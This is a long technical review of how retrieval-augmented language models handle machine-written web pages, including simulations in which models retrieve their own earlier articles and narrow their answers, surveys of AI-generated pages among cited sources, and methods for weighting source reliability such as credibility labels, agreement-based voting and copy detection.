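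| Retriever and dataset | Preference, before | After | Search quality, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, DL19 | −23.7 | +5.9 | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| ANCE, DL19 | −21.0 | +35.0 | 69.4 | 67.7 |
| TAS-B, TREC-COVID | −73.4 | −37.4 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
| BERT, TREC-COVID | −39.6 | −18.4 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| ANCE, SCIDOCS | −1.6 | +26.3 | 12.7 | 12.3 |

With the perplexity correction, search quality improved or fell by less than two points in 17 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. The exception was BERT on TREC-COVID, which lost nearly eight points. The size of the correction was harder to get right. It left about half of TAS-B's preference for machine-written text on TREC-COVID in place, but gave ANCE a clear preference for human text on SCIDOCS, where it had been almost neutral. The paper that proposed removing a direction compared the two methods across five retrievers and five datasets.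 Removing a direction left 51% of the original preference, and the perplexity correction left 65%.

The perplexity correction also favors unpredictable text, whether a person or a machine wrote it. A garbled page would gain more from it than a clear page written by a person, and a machine-written page could also gain if its publisher generated it at a higher temperature.

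## When a model retrieves its own writing

If retrievers rank machine-written pages highly, a model may use its own earlier answers as evidence. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the best restaurants in a city, has it expand the reply into an article, and publishes it. When another person asks the same question, the retriever finds the article and passes it to the model. The article looks like a separate opinion, but it repeats the model's earlier answer.

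A similar problem arises in training. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that a model trained repeatedly on its own output produces less and less varied text, which is called model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) explains this effect with a die. A fair die rolled ten times has a 16% chance of never landing on 2. If that happens and someone reweights the die to match those ten rolls, it can never roll a 2 again. Retraining a model on a limited sample of its own output can remove rare answers in the same way.

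Retrieval changes the documents a model reads but not its parameters, so removing the articles it wrote should restore its original answers. But the retrieval loop could change answers faster than retraining, because the model answers from a handful of documents. A single article is a tenth of the evidence when the model retrieves ten, but it hardly affects training on millions.

### Three simulations of the loop

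Druck and Smith simulated the loop with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using 1,019 questions that have no single right answer. Most ask for a comparison of named things, such as restaurants, products or games. The rest are more general, such as one about how to improve one's personal branding. For each question, they collected pages that ChatGPT or Google's search summaries (AI Overviews) cited in January 2026.

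In each round, the model read its documents, without web addresses and in random order, and answered the question ten times. It then expanded one or more of these answers into articles, with instructions not to change the answer itself. The three simulations differ in what happened to the articles:

- In Replace All, all the documents gave way to new articles in every round, for ten rounds.
- In Replace One, a single article took the place of one original page in each round, for 20 rounds. No original pages remained by round ten.
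- In Search, one article per round joined a pool that still held all the original pages, for up to 30 rounds. A retriever then picked the ten chunks of text that best matched the question.

A comparison question counts as collapsed when all ten answers in a round name exactly the same things. For each general question, the researchers had GPT-5.2 check ten pairs of answers and counted the question as collapsed if the model classified every pair as paraphrases. The table gives the percentage of questions that had collapsed before and after the simulation with GPT-5.2 Chat, the version ChatGPT used at the time.

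| Simulation | Comparison questions, start | End | General questions, start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 3.0 | 88.1 | 29.8 | 91.2 |
| Replace One | 3.0 | 88.1 | 21.1 | 94.7 |
| Search | 2.0 | 77.2 | 31.6 | 75.4 |

Two other models were tested only with Replace One. Claude Sonnet 4.5 collapsed on 92% of comparison questions and 98% of general ones, and Gemini 3 Pro on 80% and 69%. The researchers also ran Search with GPT-5.2 on 844 further questions, and 75% of these collapsed. In total, 1,216 of the 1,528 runs (79.6%) ended in collapse. Based on the starting rates, about 126 runs (8%) had already collapsed before the model read any of its own articles. In a control test with no added articles, the answers varied as usual and did not collapse.

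One of the questions was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" (Twitch is a live video site.) GPT-5.2 first gave ten different answers. All ten named Kai Cenat, five named xQc and two named Squeezie. After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc was in all ten, while Ninja, a frequent choice at the start, had disappeared. When the researchers ran this question nine times, a different set of names survived each time, so the outcome depended partly on which answers happened to become articles. Across the comparison questions, even items named in every initial answer dropped out 7% to 10% of the time.

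Much of the change came from the first article. In the second round of Replace One, 10% to 20% of the documents were the model's own, but 22.8% of comparison questions had already collapsed. Replacing every document at once raised this figure to only 28.7%.

The simulations leave out some things that could restore variety. Nobody publishes new pages while they run, and in two of the three, the model always receives its own articles. In the third, Search, the articles have to compete with the original pages, which is more realistic, and GPT-5.2 Chat collapsed less often. In the larger Search test, the researchers stopped a run once every sampled pair of answers had been paraphrases for four rounds in a row. Those runs had no chance to recover, which may have raised the final figure.

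### Why one article has so much influence

To find out why a single article mattered so much, Druck and Smith examined the second round of Replace One, in which one self-written article competes with the remaining original pages. The citation rate for self-written articles was 38.9%. Among the original pages, it was 9.4% for those that a detector classed as machine-written and 7.4% for human-written ones, so machine authorship in general made little difference.

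Among documents with full marks for directness, relevance and organisation, the 75 self-written articles had a citation rate of 38.2%, compared with 13.3% for the 118 original pages. The researchers limited the comparison to these documents because self-written articles might be better overall. GPT-5.2 had scored every document from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and the self-written articles scored higher on most of them. The largest gaps were 1.23 points for answering the question directly and 0.78 for relevance.

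They also fitted a regression to the citation rate $r$, which has the form

$$r=\alpha+\beta_sS+\beta_aA+\sum_{k=1}^{8}\gamma_kQ_k+e$$

where $S$ is 1 for a self-written article, $A$ is 1 for a machine-written original page, $Q_1$ to $Q_8$ are the quality scores, and $e$ is what remains unexplained. The estimate for $\beta_s$ was 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.29, and the estimate for $\beta_a$ was about zero. Before any adjustment, self-written articles were about 31 percentage points ahead of human-written pages, so the quality scores account for only about five of those points.

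The paper's abstract calls the rest "self-bias", but a self-written article has another advantage that the relevance scores may miss. The model wrote the article after reading the original pages, so it summarizes them for this exact question. An original page on streamers may mention three of the names in the model's next answer, while the summary may mention nearly all of them. Citing the summary would then make sense regardless of who wrote it. A good page about streamers and one that covers the answer name by name can both get a relevance score of 5.

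The filter results suggest that the two groups are hard to compare. About three-quarters of the 101 self-written articles, one per question, got full marks on all three qualities. Fewer than a third of the 400 or more original pages competing with them got full marks.

The machine-written original pages don't settle the question either, because other people had them written for other purposes. A better comparison would be an article that a different model, or a person, wrote from the same pages to answer the same question. Druck and Smith suggest testing one model on another's articles, and acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model favours its own articles for their content or their style. In a side result, collapse was less common when the retriever returned smaller chunks, which they take as a sign that self-written articles gain influence by giving a direct and complete answer.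 Content seems the safer explanation, since the evidence for self-preference in tasks without retrieval is mixed.

The retriever also contributed. In Search, it returned the model's own writing more often than expected from that writing's share of the pool, possibly because an article written to answer a question closely matches that question.

### Less variety, but not necessarily more errors

A collapse to ten identical lists of streamers reduces variety without making the answers wrong. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because the answers to those should agree. A person who asks once sees only one list, which may be no worse after a collapse. It does harm users as a group, who see fewer options, and the streamers who drop off the list. The original answers did not faithfully reflect opinion on the web either. A name generally appeared in more of the ten answers than of the ten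 source pages, and the number of answers levelled off once about five pages mentioned it.

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether accuracy suffers, using 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO. They collected ten Google results for each question. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, then wrote 20 articles per question by combining some of those pages. The researchers prompted it to act as a specialist in search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of getting pages to rank higher in search, and to use distinctive keywords from the originals. They added these articles to the pool one at a time over 20 rounds.

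In each round, GPT-5-nano answered from the ten highest-ranked documents, and a larger model judged whether each answer was correct. GPT-5-nano's answers never became articles, so the experiment tests how machine-written pages take over search results, but not the full loop. The researchers compared two ranking methods, BM25 and GPT-5-nano itself. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Ranking method | Machine share of the pool | Machine share of the top ten | Machine share of cited pages | Correct answers |
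|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.2 |
| BM25 | 33 | 42.9 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BM25 | 50 | 68.1 | 76.8 | 69.1 |
| BM25 | 67 | 81.0 | 87.0 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 33 | 45.1 | 52.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 67 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 70.2 |

Machine-written pages' share of the top ten grew faster than their share of the pool. At the halfway point, GPT-5-nano ranked these pages higher than BM25 did, but by the end the two methods were about level. The paper nonetheless describes GPT-5-nano's preference as consistently stronger. BM25 had tended to favour human text in earlier tests. It probably favoured machine text here because the writing prompt included keywords, which BM25 rewards.

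Part of the takeover was justified. The researchers had a model check every document against the known answer, and it judged 66.8% of the machine-written articles correct, compared with 51.7% of the original pages. By the last round, each question had 20 articles and ten original pages, so the machine share of all correct documents was

$$\frac{20\times 0.668}{20\times 0.668+10\times 0.517}\approx 72\%$$

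A method that picked correct documents at random would therefore fill 72% of the top ten with machine text. The actual figure is higher, at about 80%, but comparing it with the pool's 67% overstates the difference.

Accuracy hardly changed, and Yu, Kim and Kim call this state "deceptively healthy" because the score doesn't show the change in the evidence. They infer a loss of diversity from the machine-written share and did not measure how much the articles differed. The original web pages that the articles drew on also stayed in the pool. If machine-written articles replaced those pages, later articles would have less to draw on, but this experiment doesn't test that.

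In a second condition, the added documents were deliberately misleading, and only 38.4% of them passed the check against the known answer. With BM25, these documents made up 24% of the top ten results at the halfway point and 19% at the end, while with GPT-5-nano their share stayed below 0.1%. The answering model almost never cited them, but accuracy with BM25 still fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. The misleading documents may have displaced useful pages or influenced answers without being cited. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 1.5 points, so the drop is suggestive at best. Ranking with a language model costs much more than using BM25, which limits its use in large search systems.

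An earlier simulation, *Spiral of Silence* (2024), repeatedly added generated answers to the collection that a question-answering system searched. Search results generally improved at first, then became markedly worse over many rounds as machine text displaced human text in the results. Answer accuracy did not fall. Both studies found large changes in what the retriever returned but little change in how often the model was right.

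Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, tracked individual false claims instead of overall accuracy. Four models wrote short articles from packets of twelve items, six of which repeated a false claim and two of which gave the correct account. In one branch, two of the other four items were the models' own articles from the previous round. In the other branch, outside material replaced those two articles. By the final round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles in the branch with the models' own writing, compared with 85 of 96 in the branch with outside material. But fewer articles endorsed the claim when the packets included the models' own writing (14, compared with 22).

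One of the false claims was that a NASA briefing took place in Houston instead of Washington. When the packet included their own articles, the models stopped writing this as fact but often wrote that other people placed the event in Houston, which kept the detail available to the next writer. Liu then removed such details from the returned articles where possible, but the false claims reappeared about as often as before because the outside material still contained them.

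The effect on false claims was small, and six of the seven additional articles came from one model, Kimi-K2.6. The models were also not told to work out which account was true, and no retriever chose what they read. Across this and the other simulations, the evidence that a loop reduces variety is much stronger than the evidence that it makes answers less accurate.

### Machine-written pages among cited sources

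The loop matters in practice only if AI search systems cite pages that models wrote. Druck and Smith report that 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026 were AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. They work at Graphite, which GPTZero's *How Much of the Web is Being Written by AI?* describes as a growth agency focused on SEO and "answer engine optimization", which means getting clients' content into chatbots' answers. Such a firm stands to gain if people believe that one article can change what a chatbot recommends, though the raw data from the simulations are public.

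The figure also depends on how Druck and Smith used their detector, GPTZero. It labels a text as human, AI or mixed, and they counted mixed pages as AI-generated. A mixed page might be a machine draft that a person rewrote, or a person's article with a few machine-written paragraphs. Druck and Smith don't report what share of the cited pages were mixed. In Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study of 55,400 articles from across the web, GPTZero labelled 6.4% as mixed. If the same share held among ChatGPT's sources, no longer counting those pages as AI-generated would reduce the figure from 42.7% to about 36%.

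Counting mixed pages can make a far larger difference with another detector. *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, by Ahrefs, which sells SEO tools, classed 87.8% of pages cited by Google's AI Overviews as a mixture and 8.6% as purely human, leaving 3.6% as purely machine-written. The machine-written share of the same pages rises to about 36% if it includes those with more than 40% machine text, and to 91% if it includes those with any.

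One academic study and two company reports provide other measurements. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, submitted 712 questions to four AI search systems through their public websites and ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through the detector Pangram. *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* reports an earlier count by Graphite, Druck and Smith's firm. Lambert's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated* comes from Originality.ai, which sells a detector.

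| Measurement | Search system | Questions | What counted as machine-written | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Druck and Smith | ChatGPT | Mostly comparisons of products, places and other named things | GPTZero labels "AI" and "Mixed" | 42.7% |
| Graphite | ChatGPT and Perplexity | Ten broad categories | More than half of the text | 18% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | Politics, health and the environment | Pangram labels "Highly Likely AI" and "Likely AI" | 16% |
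| Lambert | Google AI Overviews | Health, finance, law and politics | Originality.ai's own detector | 10.4% |

The choice between Pangram and GPTZero probably doesn't explain why the academic figure is so much lower than Druck and Smith's. Allaham and Diakopoulos tried both detectors on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing machine-written text. After they resolved the mixed cases, Pangram flagged 72 articles and GPTZero 73. They also left out pages that Pangram labelled "Possibly AI", but including them would have raised the share only from 16% to about 17%.

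The questions are a more likely reason. Product comparisons attract marketing articles, whereas questions about health or politics often lead to government and academic sites. In Druck and Smith's data, the share was 45.8% for comparison questions and 27.5% for general ones. The search system also matters. In the academic audit, the share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is somewhat too low because it counts pages whose text the researchers couldn't collect as not machine-written.

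The academic estimate may also be too low. If a machine wrote all 105 test articles, Pangram missed 31% of them. If it missed the same proportion of the machine-written pages among those cited, and raised no false alarms, about 23% of the cited pages would be machine-written. But the test articles came from news and entertainment sites, and Pangram may do better or worse on other kinds of pages.

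Retrievers favour machine text in the laboratory, but it is less clear whether real search systems do. Graphite found that AI-generated pages made up 14% of the articles in Google's results but only 7% of those in first place. Google's ranking evidently didn't favour machine text there, perhaps because it depends on more than how well a page matches the question. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, report that AI Overviews cite machine-written pages more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank. The difference came mainly from cited pages that were not among the search results. Their queries came from the same dataset as Lambert's and covered the same kind of topic, so the two studies may not be independent.

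None of these measurements counts the pages that matter most for the loop, those a model wrote using its own earlier answer to the question it is now asked. A detector estimates whether a model wrote a text, but not which model or what question it was answering. It would also miss an article by a person who asked a chatbot for the best films and wrote up the list in their own words. The model could still retrieve its own answer from that article, and a reader probably couldn't tell where the list came from either.

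## Methods for making models weigh reliability

A reader model usually can't trace where a page's claims came from, so the rest of the search system has to help. It can label each document's credibility, estimate how often each source is right, make the model compare documents step by step, or remove some documents before the model reads them. All of these can change which source the model follows, but their effect on accuracy depends on how good the system's information about the sources is.

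### A label in front of each document

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced credibility-aware generation in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. The system labels each document's credibility as high, medium or low, and the language model that reads the documents is trained to take the labels into account.

The researchers built the training data from existing sets of questions and dialogues, splitting the accompanying documents into passages and sentences. A retriever scored how well each piece matched the question, and this score determined the piece's label. GPT-3.5 then received the question, the labelled pieces and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation of the answer that took the labels into account. The model being trained learned to produce this explanation from the question and the labelled pieces alone.

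The training labels therefore measured relevance, and nothing in the training taught the model to recognise an unreliable source. It learned to follow a label, whatever the label stood for. For testing, the researchers used a broader label that combined relevance $R$, source reliability $S$ (both from 1 to 3) and the document's age $T$:

$$\text{credibility}=\min\big(\max(R-\lfloor T/\text{threshold}\rfloor,\,1),\;S\big)$$

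If the threshold is one month, a closely matching news story from six weeks ago drops from 3 to 2. If its source has a reliability of 1, the label is "low" no matter how recent or relevant the story is.

One test used 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. The reader received real articles and fake ones that language models had written to support a wrong option. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two proportions of fake articles.

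| Reader | Labels shown | Half fake | Two-thirds fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No | 34.0 | 25.0 |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 60.4 | 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 51.5 | 40.2 |
| Mistral 7B, credibility training | Yes | 67.9 | 64.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary training | Yes | 48.1 | 47.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, credibility training | Yes | 47.3 | 46.5 |

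Pan and colleagues conclude that models make little use of such labels without special training. Their results for Llama 2 fit this conclusion, but ChatGPT gained 26 to 34 points from the labels without that training. Llama 2 also did as well after ordinary training, which used similar data with plain answers and no labels, as it did after credibility training, so its improvement here probably came from practice at answering questions. When three-quarters of the articles were fake, however, credibility training scored about two or six points higher, depending on which of the paper's two tables is right. Pan and colleagues did not run this comparison for Mistral.

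Credibility training had a clearer advantage on HotpotQA, where answers require combining several documents. Llama 2 scored 50.9% with it and 37.2% with ordinary training. Part of the difference may come from the format of the answers, because credibility training taught the model to explain its reasoning while ordinary training taught it to answer briefly. When the researchers prompted ChatGPT to analyse each document's content and credibility, it scored 80.6% on questions about recent events, close to the specially trained Llama 2's 82.6%. A capable model may need only an instruction, as was the case for the larger Qwen models when a prompt told them how to use sources' track records.

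The labels improved correctness in the news test because the researchers, who had commissioned the fake articles, accurately marked them as low. Label quality also mattered in other tests. Replacing the retriever's labels with perfect ones, which marked the supporting evidence as high and everything else as low, raised the trained Llama 2's score by an average of 14.4 points across three datasets. If the labels were wrong, the same training would presumably make a model follow the wrong source more closely.

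Asking a model to judge the documents itself takes fewer resources but may improve its answers only slightly. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model assessed the trustworthiness of each document before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

### A score estimated from agreement

In the simplest numerical approach, the designer chooses the reliability scores. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source. In a collection of 120 health documents, this raised precision among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. They measured precision on the retrieved documents, so the result doesn't show whether the answers improved. The method also needs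 metadata that identifies the low-credibility sources.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimated the scores from how often sources agree. Their system answers the question separately from each source's documents, groups answers that mean the same thing, and takes a weighted vote:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{u}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i=u],\qquad v_i=N\hat w_i-1$$

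Here $N$ is the number of sources, $\hat y_i$ is the answer from source $i$, $\hat w_i$ is its estimated reliability and $v_i$ is its weight. The final answer $\hat y$ is the one with the largest total weight from the sources that gave it. With six sources, a source that is right a sixth of the time has zero weight, because picking at random from six answers would do as well.

One question asked when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Three of the six sources had nothing relevant, and the other three voted as follows:

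| Answer | Estimated reliability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 0.89 | 4.34 |
| November 2018 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 11/2018 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

An unweighted vote would choose 2018 by two to one. The weighted vote chooses 2017, which is correct, by 4.34 to 1.48.

To estimate reliability without knowing any correct answers, the system first gives all sources equal weight and takes a vote on each of 200 check questions. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning answers, not counting questions it didn't answer. The system then recalculates the weights and votes again, repeating this until the values stabilize.

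The researchers tested the method on invented sources with known rates of true and false documents, where it was consistently more accurate than unweighted voting and ordinary RAG. With 1,000 sources, GPT-4o-mini was right 78.0% of the time when the system consulted all of them and 76.8% when it used only the four most reliable sources that had relevant documents. Accuracy fell to 68.9% when the system took the four most reliable sources without checking relevance, so it still needs to check relevance even when it has reliability scores.

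They also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account from Google News results. The estimates were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, compared with 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738 from fact-checks. These are good estimates, but news coverage of a politician's claims may include the fact-checkers' own verdicts. Hwang and colleagues say the method is harder to apply to specialised topics, where there are fewer sources to compare. It also needs regular updates, and would not detect a recent hack of a normally reliable account.

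### When sources copy each other

Voting works when sources make different mistakes, because the correct answer is then the one they are most likely to share. Copying breaks this. Suppose that sources A and B work independently and are each right 80% of the time. Source C is right 40% of the time, and D and E copy everything from C. If A and B never make the same mistakes as C, the method produces these figures:

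| Source | True reliability | Estimated reliability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.6 each |
| C, D and E | 0.40 | 1.00 | 4 each |

C and its copies win every vote by at least three to two, so their estimated reliability is 100%, even though C is right only 40% of the time. A agrees with them only when A and C are both right, which happens in $0.8\times0.4=32\%$ of cases. The second round gives the same winners, so the estimates stop changing.

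Hwang and colleagues' method does not check for copying, but database researchers have studied the problem for years. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) describes how copies inflate a simple vote. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) explains that a shared false value is strong evidence of copying, while a shared true value is weak evidence. If two independent sources are each wrong 20% of the time and there are 50 equally likely wrong answers, they will both be right in 64% of cases but make the same mistake in only 0.08%. Independent sources are therefore very unlikely to share several mistakes.

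A system can then count likely copies for less. In a method that *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes, sources with the same answer are put in order, and each one's vote is

$$\text{vote}_i=\prod_{j\text{ before }i}\big(1-c\,P_{ij}\big)$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that sources $i$ and $j$ are dependent and $c$ is the probability that a copier copied this particular value. With $P_{ij}=0.95$ and $c=0.8$, C has one vote, D has 0.24 and E has 0.06. Their total falls from 3 to 1.30, so A and B win whenever they agree.

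Copying between sources is harder to detect when the pages are machine-written. *Data Fusion* (2015) counts two sources as copying if both derive data from a common source, but its model handles only direct copying. Two websites that publish answers from the same chatbot may never have copied each other, and the chatbot isn't among the documents a system can compare. Their shared mistakes could still reveal the connection. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes methods that look for broader correlations between sources, but a system would need enough checkable claims from each website to find such correlations.

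### A procedure for comparing documents

Some methods change how the model reads the documents instead of scoring them. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) has the model first identify what kind of disagreement the documents contain, if any, and then answer with citations. This is useful because the right response depends on the kind of disagreement. If one page is out of date, the model should use the newer one, but if researchers disagree, it should report both views.

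In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built RAMDocs, a dataset that mixes several kinds of conflict. It has 500 questions with an average of 5.5 documents each. A question about when Michael Jordan was born, for example, has two valid answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor of the same name. Another document gives 1998, a false answer the researchers substituted for the correct one. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer in the documents and no false one.

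The MADAM-RAG method gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy, the aggregator, summarises the answers and explains which ones seem valid. The first copies read this summary and can revise their answers, for up to three rounds. Because each copy starts with only one document, an answer found in a single document is less likely to be overlooked when several documents support a different one.

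The table compares this with an ordinary prompt containing all the documents. FaithEval is a set of questions that each have one correct answer but come with conflicting documents. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | FaithEval, ordinary | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, ordinary | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3 | 43.1 | 32.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5 | 57.7 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
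| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

MADAM-RAG improved accuracy substantially on FaithEval but only slightly on RAMDocs, where Llama's gain of 1.8 points on 500 questions could be due to chance. Repeating the discussion added 5.3 points to Llama's FaithEval score, about a third of the total gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from reading the documents separately and summarising the results.

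This procedure gives the model no information about which source is reliable, so to reject 1998 it has to rely on its memory, the other documents or something odd in the text. Memory plausibly helps on FaithEval, where GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0% without documents, ten points more than with the ordinary prompt. The false documents may also be unusually easy to reject, as passages with swapped answers were in earlier experiments. Even so, all the methods got worse as the researchers added up to three false documents to questions with two true ones, though MADAM-RAG still scored highest.

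These three models date from 2024. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) uses RAMDocs with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and reports practical gains from locating contradictory claims and repairing the claim set. Because this is a different task, the results don't show how well newer models would do with MADAM-RAG. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) includes a Chinese–English version of RAMDocs with 300 examples, but nobody has completed a human audit of them.

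### Removing documents before the model reads them

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) builds a graph of contradictions between retrieved documents, then keeps the largest group in which no two documents contradict each other. When groups tie for largest, a reliability ranking of the documents helps choose between them. The method can improve correctness if most of the retrieved documents are right. But copies of a false page never contradict each other, so the method has the same weakness as voting.

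A system could also use credibility labels to discard documents instead of showing the labels to the model. Pan and colleagues argue against this because the labels are imprecise and useful documents would be lost, but their own results are mixed. On questions about recent events, where many documents were out of date, all seven models without credibility training did better when low-credibility documents were removed than when they were labelled. ChatGPT, for example, scored 76.9% with removal and 67.3% with labels.

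Six of the seven did worse on the fake news questions. This is surprising, because removing low-credibility documents should have removed every fake article. One possible reason is that the label also depends on relevance. A real article that matched the question poorly would have been labelled low-credibility too, and removing it could leave the model with no evidence.

Removing all machine-written text is a cruder filter, because it uses authorship as a substitute for reliability. In the experiment that set generated passages against Wikipedia, removing GPT-4's own passages would have cut its accuracy on the Natural Questions conflicts from 61.5% to 40.5%, while removing Llama2-7b's would have helped a great deal. The filter's value depends on which model wrote the text, which an AI detector can't identify if it only separates human from machine writing.

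Filtering machine-written pages out of search results would also remove correct ones. In the simulation by Yu, Kim and Kim, the machine-written articles were correct more often than the original pages.

Detectors also make mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 100 retrieved pages are machine-written. A detector misses 30% of them, about the rate estimated earlier for Pangram, and wrongly flags 5% of the human-written pages. The filter then removes 14 machine-written pages and four human-written ones, but six of the remaining 82 are still machine-written. It also leaves in false pages written by people, unless the detector flags them by mistake.

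Better detectors wouldn't settle how a filter should treat mixed text, such as a chatbot's draft that a doctor corrected or a doctor's article that a chatbot tidied up. By Ahrefs' estimates, a filter that rejected pages containing any machine text would remove nearly all the pages that Google's AI Overviews cite, while one that rejected only purely machine-written pages would remove very few. Druck and Smith counted mixed pages as AI-generated, which is reasonable for a rough estimate but would be a drastic rule for deciding what a model may read.

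Filtering is easier to justify when the aim is to keep answers varied. A model's own earlier articles can narrow its answers even if they are accurate, so removing them could help even without making the answers more correct. However, a general detector can't identify which articles that particular model wrote. Correcting the retriever's preference for machine-written text would at least stop such pages from ranking higher because of their style, without excluding them.

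### Who ranks the sources

Credibility labels can serve purposes other than accuracy. Pan and colleagues suggest giving higher credibility to documents that match a user's interests, so that the model personalises its recommendations. They also suggest that a company could give its private data high credibility to settle conflicts with public databases. Both uses are sensible, but the label then reflects a preference or a policy, and a model trained to follow labels treats it the same way as a label based on accuracy.

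Schuster and colleagues say that no source ranking is right in every context. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but point out that lobbyists can influence institutions and that members of marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than an official account. A fixed ranking with government at the top would be wrong in such cases even if a model followed it carefully, and training the model to ignore repetition wouldn't correct the ranking.

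Estimating reliability from agreement avoids choosing trusted sources by hand, but it lets whoever publishes the largest number of seemingly independent pages decide what counts as reliable. Track records based on checked claims are better where they exist. They should be specific to a subject, since a registry that is reliable about birth dates may be unreliable about medicine. They also depend on which claims someone chose to check. Politician A's score of 0.165, for instance, is the share of true statements among those that the fact-checkers selected, and they may well have selected the doubtful ones. A search company that uses such scores should therefore publish them and explain how it calculated them, so that sources and users can challenge mistakes.

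Another option is to show the user both answers with their sources. *MemToC* (2026), which tests conflicts between a model's memory and the output of a tool such as a search program, had two people choose the best response in 100 scenarios. They generally preferred a reply that pointed out the disagreement to one that chose an answer without mentioning it. When both answers were wrong, they preferred a statement of uncertainty to an unexplained refusal. The sample was small, and the study did not test whether people would pick the right answer after seeing the response they preferred.

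Showing both answers suits the question about Michael Jordan, where both are true, and contentious questions where informed people disagree. It works less well when one answer is simply wrong. A reply that listed 1998 next to the two real birth years would fail on RAMDocs, and a user might take all three seriously. A system could state one answer when the evidence strongly favours it and show the alternatives when the evidence is close, but it needs some estimate of reliability to tell these cases apart. It should also flag pages that seem to share an origin, because a user who sees five links under one answer and two under the other will probably treat each link as separate support.
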